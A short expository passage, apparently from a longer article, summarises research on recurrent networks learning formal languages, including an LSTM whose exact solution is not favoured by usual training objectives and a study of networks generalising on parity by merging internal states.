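Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir followed this up in 2024 with an LSTM that provably recognises a simple formal language. They found that its weights were an optimum of the description-length score but not of the usual training objectives, even with the standard penalties for large weights. If this holds more widely, ordinary training would tend to move a network away from an exact solution even if it started there, which would be a more basic reason for errors than gaps in the training data.

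A 2025 study by Loek van Rossem and Andrew Saxe is more encouraging about ordinary training. They trained recurrent networks on parity (whether the number of 1s is odd). With enough training data, the networks changed abruptly from fitting the examples to generalising to sequences far longer than any in the training set. Van Rossem and Saxe attribute this to the merging of internal states, in which prefixes that require the same future answers come to share a state vector, until the network behaves like a finite automaton. For parity, that would leave two tight clusters of state vectors. One could then check whether a particular trained network has reached this point exactly by finding two regions such that a 0 maps each region into itself and a 1 maps each into the other.
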